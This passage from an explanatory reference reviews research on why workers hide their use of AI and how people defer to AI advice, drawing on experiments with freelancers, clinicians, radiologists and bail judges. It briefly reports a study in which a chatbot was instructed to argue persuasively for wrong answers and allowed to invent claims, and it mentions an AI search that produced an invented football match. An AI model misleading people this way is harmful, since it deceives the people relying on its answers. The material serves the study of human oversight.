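The most informative experiment is in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, 449 of whom remained after one withdrew their data. Each worker identified 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 options such as a bear, a bicycle or an oven. An AI system then gave its own answer. If it disagreed with the worker, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

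The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay, partly on the basis of scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. The specialist would see how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so there was no official reason to mark anyone down for using it.

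| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, where the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers relied on the AI less when the specialist could see it, and they made more mistakes as a result. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the small difference in first-answer accuracy could easily be due to chance.

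Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible by telling them the specialist already knew that all the candidates had been carefully screened and had a good record on Upwork. He expected this to soften the effect, but it made no measurable difference. Switching fell by 4.6 points among the reassured workers and 4.0 points among the rest. Workers often said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. A manager who tells staff "we know you're all excellent, so please be open about AI" might get the same response.

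To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether a sentence in their public feedback on Upwork, where future employers would see it, praised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Only 11.9% of the private group chose confidence. Almog told the others that the feedback would also say whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and 25.8% of them chose confidence. He had also reminded them that heavy reliance might worry employers and that the sentence could help, which may have led some to choose confidence. But in a later questionnaire that didn't involve this choice, workers ranked confidence in their judgement as the least important trait to signal in general and the most important when a job involves AI. Signatories are likely to have a stronger fear of seeming to lack this confidence, since employers appoint them for their judgement.

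Almog's university was concerned that the feedback could harm heavy AI users, so he asked the workers whose reliance was visible if they wanted that information left out. About 30% did, and he removed it for everyone. This is the closest the experiment came to measuring concealment. During the task, workers couldn't hide how much they relied on the AI, so they could only rely on it less. A worker in an ordinary office could rely on it just as much and hide this by using a private phone.

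The effect doesn't require a financial motive. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, ran a similar task with 220 people who would never work for him again. At the end, each had a video call of a minute or two to hear whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. That group used the AI 4.5 percentage points less and was 2.7 points less accurate, even though mistakes could cost them the bonus and the call couldn't affect it.

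The clearest sign of this fear is that people are open about using AI with some people but hide it from others. *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 computing students in the United States, and eight said they told only close friends or people who already used AI openly. One switched tabs when a professor walked behind him. Another said she would turn her screen brightness "way down". Some felt ashamed even when the course allowed AI, and often kept using it anyway. An overseer can therefore ask "who knows that you use this?" as well as "do you use this?". If everyone on the team knows except the manager, fear of the manager's opinion is a good first guess.

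### How much reliance does the fear remove?

Almog also made a simple model of the workers' choice. Suppose a worker is 70% sure that an image shows a dog, and the AI, which is right 85% of the time, answers "bear". If only accuracy counts, she should switch to the AI's answer, as she should whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own.

Now suppose the evaluator takes something off her score each time she switches. Let *p* be her confidence in her own answer, *κ* the AI's accuracy and *λ* the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. Switching improves her chance of being right by *κ* − *p*, so it is worth doing only if that gain is at least as large as the penalty:

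switch if *κ* − *p* ≥ *λ*, which is the same as *p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*.

*λ* can be estimated from scores that 93 of the workers Almog rehired gave to other workers' profiles. He paid them according to how many correct answers their eventual partner gave in the second job, so they had no financial reason to care about AI use for its own sake. They still penalized three switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, which makes *λ* about a third. The threshold then becomes 0.85 − 0.33, or about 0.52. The worker who is 70% sure of her answer, "dog", now keeps it and gives up 15 percentage points of accuracy on that image to avoid looking dependent. If she were only 40% sure, she would switch whether or not anyone was watching.

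In practice, the workers changed their behaviour much less than this. As a rough illustration, suppose their confidence when the AI disagreed had been spread evenly between a pure guess and certainty. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.52 would then have cut switching from 84% to 49%. Switching actually fell from 64% to 56%, which under the same assumption fits a penalty of about 0.08. One likely reason is that the estimate of a third came from workers judging each other afterwards, and they may have expected the HR specialist to judge less harshly.

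Even the private group ignored the AI too often. Its members got 79.1% right, but would have got 85% by always following it. The visible group fell 8.6 points short of that 85%, and visibility accounts for only 2.7 of those points. Fear of judgement made a difference here, but overconfidence or distrust of the AI probably mattered more.

### Are people right to be afraid?

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) described each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a work task. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone about it. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who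 had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups.

In the third experiment, people played managers hiring a candidate, and their pay depended on how well that candidate did. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who did often preferred daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. So the penalty isn't universal, and people who are unsure of their boss's views may do well to find out whether the boss uses AI.

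*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than someone who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of some of these effects: students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed AI use fell by 20%. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had checked its work, and when disclosure was compulsory.

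But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Someone who has used AI and wants to keep people's trust therefore has to choose between disclosing it, which will almost certainly lose them some trust, and hiding it, which will lose them more if they are exposed.

The experiment closest to consequential decisions is *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025). In it, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 when the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main tool for making it. The drop from 5.93 to 3.79 is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for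 this kind of study. On average, the same clinicians thought generative AI was useful for accuracy.

The clinicians may have been fair to think less of a doctor who uses AI as the main tool for choosing a drug, since that doctor may well be deferring to it. The drop to 4.99 is harder to defend, because a careful doctor might check their own decision against a second source. The sample was also self-selected. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

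Patients seem to react similarly. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* describes an experiment in which 1,030 people assessed invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which counts against the idea that the stigma will fade as a new generation takes over.

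In office studies, the penalty appears even when the work is identical. In March and April 2026, the software company Atlassian showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email from an imaginary colleague. Those who also saw a note saying that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project. When the note said that AI had helped the colleague support the team and client, 51% would recommend them, compared with 43% when it said that AI had saved the colleague time. Both figures were lower than when there was no note. Atlassian's headline was that AI users seemed ten times lazier, but their laziness rating may still be low if the rating for other colleagues was very low.

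The laziness penalty almost vanished among participants who said their own teams celebrate AI. Culture may be the fix, as Atlassian thinks, but nobody assigned those people to their teams at random. People who like AI may both join such teams and judge AI users kindly.

Findings differ on whether some groups are penalized more than others for using AI. According to *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such differences by age or gender. An overseer shouldn't assume that the staff who disclose least are the least honest, because they may face a larger penalty for disclosing.

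Nearly all of these experiments asked people to judge a stranger from a short description. Reif told Dolan that the effect may be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person. Almog's reassurance treatment is a reason not to count on that, though being told someone has a good record is a poor substitute for having worked with them for years.

### Fear for one's job and the private advantage

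Fear of losing one's job is easy to confuse with fear of being judged, but it calls for a different response. A worker may be sure her manager would admire her skill with AI, and still worry that the manager would then see how much of her job AI can do. In Ivanti's survey, as many people feared extra work as feared job cuts.

The evidence that people hide AI use out of fear for their jobs is weaker, because it consists mainly of what people say. Almog ruled out this motive in his experiment by fixing the number of second jobs in advance, so that using the AI couldn't reduce the work available. The workers still used the AI less, which shows that image concerns alone can reduce use, but not how much job fears would add.

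People who hide their reliance on AI because they fear for their jobs may admit to using it but be vague about how much time it saves. They may also say it helps with wording when it does the central part of their work. An employer can test for this fear by making a credible promise that time saved won't lead to job cuts or higher targets for, say, a year. If people then report much more AI use, fear for their jobs was probably one of their reasons for hiding it. If nothing changes, either they had another reason or they didn't believe the promise.

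Other people hide AI use because they benefit from hiding it. HEC Paris, a business school, ran a study with 130 mid-level managers at a large consulting firm. Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI* reports that the managers rated work made with ChatGPT more favourably, but undervalued the effort behind it when they knew about its use. They also had trouble spotting ChatGPT use unless someone told them. An analyst who didn't disclose her AI use could therefore get credit both for the better work and for effort she hadn't made.

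Someone who hides AI use to protect an advantage has reason to hide it from colleagues as well as from the boss, because colleagues compete with each other. The students who told their friends but hid it from professors showed roughly the opposite pattern. Other signs of this motive are a sudden, unexplained rise in output and reluctance to show anyone how the work is done. Neither proves much alone, because the person may have become better at the job.

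### Unclear rules and bans

Some people would disclose if they knew what to disclose. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and asked 145 clients what AI use they allowed. They then showed real clients' AI policies to 100 more freelancers and asked what each policy meant.

The freelancers often misread the policies, thinking that strict ones allowed more than they did and that generous ones allowed less. The worst confusion about specific tasks came from policies that allowed AI for "minor" or "major" tasks, because freelancers and clients disagreed about which tasks were which. For example, freelancers consistently called drafting an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Clients also used phrases such as "using AI with common sense", which don't help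 a freelancer decide whether to mention using a chatbot.

Clear bans were easier to understand, but freelancers often read them as a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would only prove that they had broken the rule. One participant thought the benefits of using AI so outweighed the risks that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Clients with a ban, however, expected freelancers who broke it to say so.

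Students react to unclear rules in much the same way. In *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), several students of academic English told interviewers they hesitated to disclose because nobody had told them how much help was acceptable. Uncertainty about the policy also made them more afraid of a bad evaluation, so the two reasons were hard to separate. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) reports that worried students often disclosed selectively. A student might admit that AI checked the grammar but not that it wrote the outline. An overseer who receives a disclosure should therefore ask what else the AI did.

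Overseers can test whether their rules are clear without asking anyone to confess. They can write ten short examples of AI use, such as "asked a chatbot to summarise the claimant's medical records", and ask staff which ones are allowed and which they would have to report. If experienced staff give different answers, unclear rules are at least part of the problem. If everyone knows the use is not allowed, but website logs show regular visits to chatbots, the ban is probably leading staff to hide their use. MPs saw evidence that the Copilot search in Birmingham was unauthorised. That would have given anyone who knew about it a reason to keep quiet, but no public account establishes that this was the motive.

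### Nothing to report

Many people who don't mention AI aren't trying to hide it. Hwang and colleagues found that most of the freelancers they interviewed did not keep quiet out of fear. The largest group, 16 of the 41, said they would disclose AI use only if the client asked, and three said they wouldn't disclose it at all. One compared volunteering the information to telling your boss which software you use to send emails.

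Many freelancers also thought clients already knew. Nearly two thirds believed clients could usually recognise AI use from the work alone, and one took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less confident that they could spot it. About a quarter of clients expected freelancers to bring up AI use unprompted, but fewer than one in ten freelancers said they would.

This reason is fairly easy to recognise, because people who see nothing to report usually answer a direct question readily and in detail. Someone who is afraid is more likely to ask why you want to know. The question has to be specific, because someone whose idea of important differs from yours may sincerely answer "no" to "Did you use AI for anything important?"

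That difference can matter a lot in important decisions. Both freelancers and clients commonly saw looking up information with AI as minor, but clients saw research as major when it fed into an important document. The search that produced the invented West Ham match was this kind of task, since looking up an old fixture hardly feels like letting AI help make a decision.

Silence about AI use is also weak evidence of whether people stand behind their work. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, surveyed people about work they had done with AI and got 64 usable responses, mostly from heavy users. Some were proud of the work but reluctant to mention AI because they thought others would assume it had done everything. People who were cautiously open to disclosing preferred to describe what the AI had done rather than label the work. An overseer who offers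 only a box marked "AI used" may therefore get less candour than one who gives people room to explain.

### When hiding pays

For people who hide AI use deliberately, the choice can be written as an inequality. It is this reference's own simplification and none of the experiments tested it. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing, *E* the cost of being exposed and *q* the chance of discovery as the person sees it. Hiding pays as long as

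*q* × *E* < *D*.

If disclosure would do a person 10 units of harm, on whatever scale matters to them, and exposure would do 25, hiding leaves them better off on average until the chance of discovery reaches 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. Schilke and Reimann support the assumption that exposure does more harm than disclosure, but the two numbers are invented, and a real person's ratio could be very different.

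The inequality helps to explain why bans encourage silence. If admitting to AI use brings the same punishment as being caught, *D* and *E* are both 25, and hiding leaves people better off unless discovery is certain. A private advantage also encourages silence, because disclosure would end it. If the advantage is worth 5, someone who discloses loses 15 in total, and the break-even chance rises from 40% to 60%.

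A direct question can also discourage people from hiding their use of AI. Someone who never mentioned it can say later that it didn't seem important, but someone who denied it has lied, which makes exposure worse. If that raises the penalty for exposure from 25 to 50, hiding is worthwhile only while the chance of discovery is below 20%. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann write that the threat of exposure can get people to follow a disclosure rule if the organisation enforces it strictly. But enforcement requires a reliable way to find hidden use, and careful people are hard to catch.

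People who see nothing to report aren't weighing the risk of discovery, so threatening them will probably do little except give them a reason to start hiding their reliance on AI.

### Watching people can make their decisions worse

The workers in Almog's study had no way to hide their reliance on AI, and their decisions got worse. This is a reason to doubt that overseers should make all reliance visible.

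The workers who knew they were being watched did about as well as if they had rejected some of the AI's advice at random, so they don't seem to have become better at picking out its bad answers. Almog checked this by taking the private group's results and reversing 14% of their switches at random, which brought their reliance down to the visible group's level. The AI had improved the private group's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. After the reversals, the improvement was 20.4 points, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

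This result depends on the task. The AI was more accurate than any worker alone, so rejecting more of its answers very likely made decisions worse. Where the AI is often wrong and the reviewer is an expert, the same nervousness could improve decisions. An overseer needs to know which situation applies before treating a fall in reliance as an improvement.

Suppose a hospital starts showing supervisors how often each radiologist departs from the AI's diagnosis, and the radiologists begin to overrule it more. They may be exercising independent judgement, or they may be protecting their reputations at their patients' expense. The hospital can find out which by following up the extra disagreements and counting how often the radiologist was right. It might also keep the figures for auditors and leave them out of performance reviews, so that the doctors have less reason to disagree with the AI just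 to look independent.

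## How to tell deference from ordinary use of advice

Two caseworkers can read the same AI recommendation and sign the same decision, one because she checked the file and agreed, the other because checking is tedious. Their paperwork may be identical, but they differ in what they would have done if the AI had recommended something else. Nobody can rerun a past decision to find out, but researchers can approximate this by changing the advice people receive and seeing whether their decisions change.

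### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, gets advice, and then makes a final estimate. *Weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

Suppose a planner thinks a repair will take 40 hours. An AI system estimates 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 hours across the 20-hour gap between the two estimates, so she gave the advice a weight of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she had adopted it completely.

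Whether 0.75 is too much weight depends on the advisor. If the advice comes from one other person who knows about as much as she does, she should usually average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) told people that an algorithm had based its advice on 314 other people's estimates. People should have given that advice a weight of nearly 1, but they gave it 0.34.

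Weight of advice measures reliance but can't identify deference. The planner may have moved to 55 because the AI's answer reminded her that the parts come from abroad, or because she didn't want to argue with the software. Group averages are even less informative. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the AI's answer, or that half the group ignored it and the other half copied it, and an overseer would worry only about the copying.

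The measure also fails when the advice comes first, as it usually does at work. A risk score sits at the top of the file, or a chatbot has drafted the letter before anyone has formed a view. Without a first estimate, nobody can measure how far the person moved toward the advice. Asking the planner afterwards what she would have said on her own doesn't solve this, because she has already seen the advice.

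Laboratory studies usually ask people for a first estimate before showing them advice, which probably makes them look more independent than they are at work. Bogert (2021) explains in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* that the first estimate acts as an anchor. People judge later advice against it, and discount that advice more than if they had heard it first. An employer could make staff record an estimate before showing them the AI's, but this would change the behaviour the employer was trying to measure.

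### Do people trust algorithms too much or too little?

The modern argument about this started with *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people played the role of a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Beforehand, one group watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. A second group made 15 predictions themselves, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

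The model forecast better than people did in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts (their own or another participant's), 610 saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In most of the studies, people's confidence in the model fell after they saw its errors, while their confidence in human forecasts hardly changed after they saw larger human errors.

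Four years later, Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read that the answer was 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

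The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. People in the label experiments never found out how accurate the algorithm was. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while those who hadn't seen any mistakes either favored it or were indifferent. A caseworker might trust a new system too much at first and too little after one embarrassing error.

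Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgement they would use instead. Logg and colleagues repeated one of the earlier forecasting tasks with 403 people. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but when it was their own, only 66% did. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. A signatory, too, is nearly always choosing between an algorithm's advice and their own judgement.

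The effect of task type is less consistent. Bogert cites studies in which people preferred human advice on matters of taste, such as jokes and dating, but the attraction experiment found the opposite. An overseer can't assume that staff will be sceptical of AI just because a decision is subjective.

A low weight of advice does not prove good judgement either. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so they were less accurate than members of the public who had received an algorithm's advice.

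### What happens when the advice is wrong

All those advisors gave only a number, but a chatbot can also give reasons for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people resist a chatbot that gives reasons for the wrong answer.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on science, probability and logic, each with two options. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. After each conversation, the student answered again and learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student.

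In that last conversation, students switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the students were very unsure. Still, students who had just seen the model get all four answers wrong had little reason to switch.

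The students noticed the failures. Those with the always-wrong model rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 among those whose model had always been right. Many followed it anyway. So a signatory who says "I know it makes mistakes" has not shown that she would catch one.

In the four experiments, people learned to tell a helpful model from an unhelpful one only when they got feedback, and even then the learning was limited. People who were told the right answers along the way followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Those who weren't told followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Many workplaces resemble the version without feedback. An officer who refuses a benefit claim may never hear whether the refusal was right, and a claimant who gives up looks the same in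 the statistics as one who was never eligible.

The participants were students answering puzzles with little at stake, and the model was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up. An ordinary chatbot may not argue for its wrong answers as forcefully. But the students had read a warning that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, which is roughly the safeguard many workplace policies offer.

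People's opinions of a chatbot are a poor guide to whether they will act on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or did not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donations did not vary with who had advised them. A survey of how much staff trust AI therefore can't replace a test of what they do with its advice.

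### Doctors and planted errors

Experiments with doctors are closer to consequential decisions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference |
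|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

An overseer can use the last column without having a first estimate, which weight of advice requires. If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, the AI's suggestion decided roughly 37 of every 100 readings by very experienced radiologists and 60 of every 100 by inexperienced ones. These figures are probably upper limits on deference. Anyone who copies the AI is right when it is right and wrong when it is wrong, so the difference includes all the copying, but it also includes readings by radiologists who reexamined the images and were honestly misled.

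More experienced radiologists did better, but even the veterans got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. The security professionals, by contrast, ignored nearly all advice. One possible reason is that the radiologists had just seen ten good suggestions in a row, while the security professionals had no track record by which to judge the advice and had already committed to an estimate.

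*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each of 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors got correct recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Every doctor had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically.

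*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups used the optional recommendations. Doctors given correct advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. Since the faulty advice was limited to half of the cases, the gap on those cases would be about 37 points if the errors did not affect diagnoses in the other half.

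The trial compared faulty advice with correct advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, compared their performance with and without AI advice. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The tenfold figure is probably about odds, since a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less. The drop below the unaided level matters more for oversight, because it means that some people gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

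### Same accuracy, lower standards

Advice can also change how people judge without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a given theme. Some people worked alone. Others got a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra help such as an explanation. The rest got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

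Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and those who also saw an explanation needed the least. People given tools but no recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working alone. They also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

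The researchers measured this standard with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true cases from false ones from their threshold for saying yes. If *H* is the share of true cases a person accepts, *F* is the share of false cases they accept, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the threshold is

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Suppose an investigator reviews 100 files that contain fraud and 100 that don't, and on her own flags 70 of the fraudulent files and 10 of the innocent ones. In the experiment, a plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19. If hers fell by that much and she remained equally good at telling the files apart, she would flag about 76 fraudulent files and 14 innocent ones. Her correct decisions would rise from 160 to about 162, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would see a small improvement and miss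 that about four more innocent people had come under suspicion.

This falls short of deference, because such an investigator weighs the evidence and could still say no. The people in the experiment were members of the public solving word puzzles, but the result is still a reason to count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately when checking whether an AI advisor has changed how staff decide.

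### Bail judges and the value of cover

Advice can change what people expect to be blamed for, as well as what they believe. The best evidence for the first effect comes from Albright (2024), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail decisions in Kentucky.

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains that from March 2011 the score ran from 0 to 24, with more points for more serious risk factors. Judges could already see the score, but in June 2011 the state began adding a recommendation to be lenient if it was below a cut-off. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) describes the natural experiment this change created. Judges had the same prediction before and after June, but only cases below the cut-off gained a recommendation, so a jump in leniency in those cases is very likely due to the recommendation.

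Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. This is a relative increase, so if judges had been lenient in 50 of every 100 such cases without the recommendations, they would be lenient in 70 with them. The estimate has varied as the research developed, with 50% in an earlier set of slides and 30–40% in Albright (2025).

The judges changed their decisions even though they had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected them from blame. If someone commits a violent crime after being released, the judge is safer having followed official advice than having relied on a hunch. The results are consistent with this explanation, although we can't tell from court data what a judge was thinking.

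According to Albright's slides, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. If every judge had deferred, race would have made no difference among defendants with the same score. Judges were therefore using their own discretion, and some of it may well have been worse than deference.

### When someone may ask for reasons

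People can use a recommendation to deflect blame only if others know about it. The Kentucky judges could point to an official tool, but an officer who secretly asks a chatbot can't use its answer as an excuse without admitting to having asked. Being answerable to someone might therefore lead people to favour official advice over unofficial advice.

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) tested part of this with 410 people recruited online. Each person imagined owning a house and estimated its value. Some did so privately, to decide whether to sell it, and others did so for a loan application, where a lender would review the figure. They then received advice from either an estate agent or a valuation algorithm, and the advised value was always 6% below their own estimate. Some people also read that 90% of the advisor's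 valuations were accurate.

Without the accuracy figure, people deciding whether to sell gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.53, while people filling in the loan application gave it 0.72. People seem to have relied on the algorithm more when they expected scrutiny, perhaps because a computer's valuation looks objective. In a follow-up experiment, people preferred the algorithm to a human more strongly when their goal was to be objective than when it was to be accurate.

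Among people deciding whether to sell, the accuracy figure raised the algorithm's weight from 0.53 to 0.65. For the loan application, the algorithm's weight was about the same without the figure (0.72) as with it (0.70), but the estate agent's weight rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect questions notice the 10% of valuations that are wrong, and forgive a human for these errors more easily than they forgive a machine.

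Participants in this experiment didn't have to justify anything to a real lender, and the pressure they imagined was mild. People filling in the loan application rated their worry about justifying the advice to others at 3.82 out of 7 on average, and people deciding whether to sell rated theirs at 3.44. The experiment is weak evidence for how a finance director behaves before an audit, but it does show that accountability doesn't always reduce reliance on AI. It did for Almog's freelancers, who used the AI less when an evaluator could see. They feared looking unsure of themselves, whereas someone filling in a loan form may fear looking biased. Before predicting how scrutiny will affect reliance, an overseer should find out what the staff think they would be criticised for.

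No published experiment appears to measure both how much people relied on AI and whether those same people admitted it. Aghazadeh and colleagues measured reliance and asked about worry over justifying it, but didn't ask anyone to admit it. Jones and colleagues asked their students whether they had looked up answers elsewhere, which was against the rules, and promised that a yes wouldn't affect their compensation. In the first experiment, one of the 140 students they recruited said yes. But the researchers had no record of what the students had done, so they couldn't tell how many had looked up answers without admitting it.

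Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. People could make a first estimate, see the AI's advice, give a final answer, and then explain to an interviewer how they had reached it. Nobody yet knows whether people who give the advice a weight near 1 would mention the AI less often than those who give it a weight of 0.3. If they did, failing to mention the AI would be a warning sign. If both groups mentioned it equally often, overseers would have to stop drawing conclusions from its omission.

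### When following the AI is the better choice

The ideal signatory shouldn't often disagree with the AI where it is clearly better than she is. Companies are already building AI systems for diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes one of them, MAI-DxO, which mimics a panel of doctors with different approaches. As a hypothetical example, suppose a diagnostic system is right on 83% of very hard cases, and a physician working without it is right on 36%.

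If the physician's successes were independent of the AI's, then on 100 of these cases they would both be right on about 30, the AI alone on 53, and the physician alone on 6. She would get 83 right by always following the AI. If misplaced confidence led her to keep her own answer whenever they disagreed, she would get 36 right, 47 fewer than by following the AI. If she somehow knew exactly when to overrule it, she would get 89 right, six more than by always following it.

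Good advice is of little use to someone who can't tell when to follow it, and the evidence on how well physicians and AI do together is discouraging. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. In an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a language model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians.

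*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than chance. Telling the judges to show more independence would probably have led most of them to make worse decisions. But the other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm, which is a good reason not to abolish discretion.

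The case for deference is strong wherever someone has tested the AI on the same kind of decision and found it clearly better than the people who sign off on it. The planted-error experiments don't refute this, because they made the AI wrong far more often than a good system would be, to produce enough errors to study. A radiologist who copies a system that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 will make many mistakes, but her patients may be better off if she copies one that is wrong once in a thousand.

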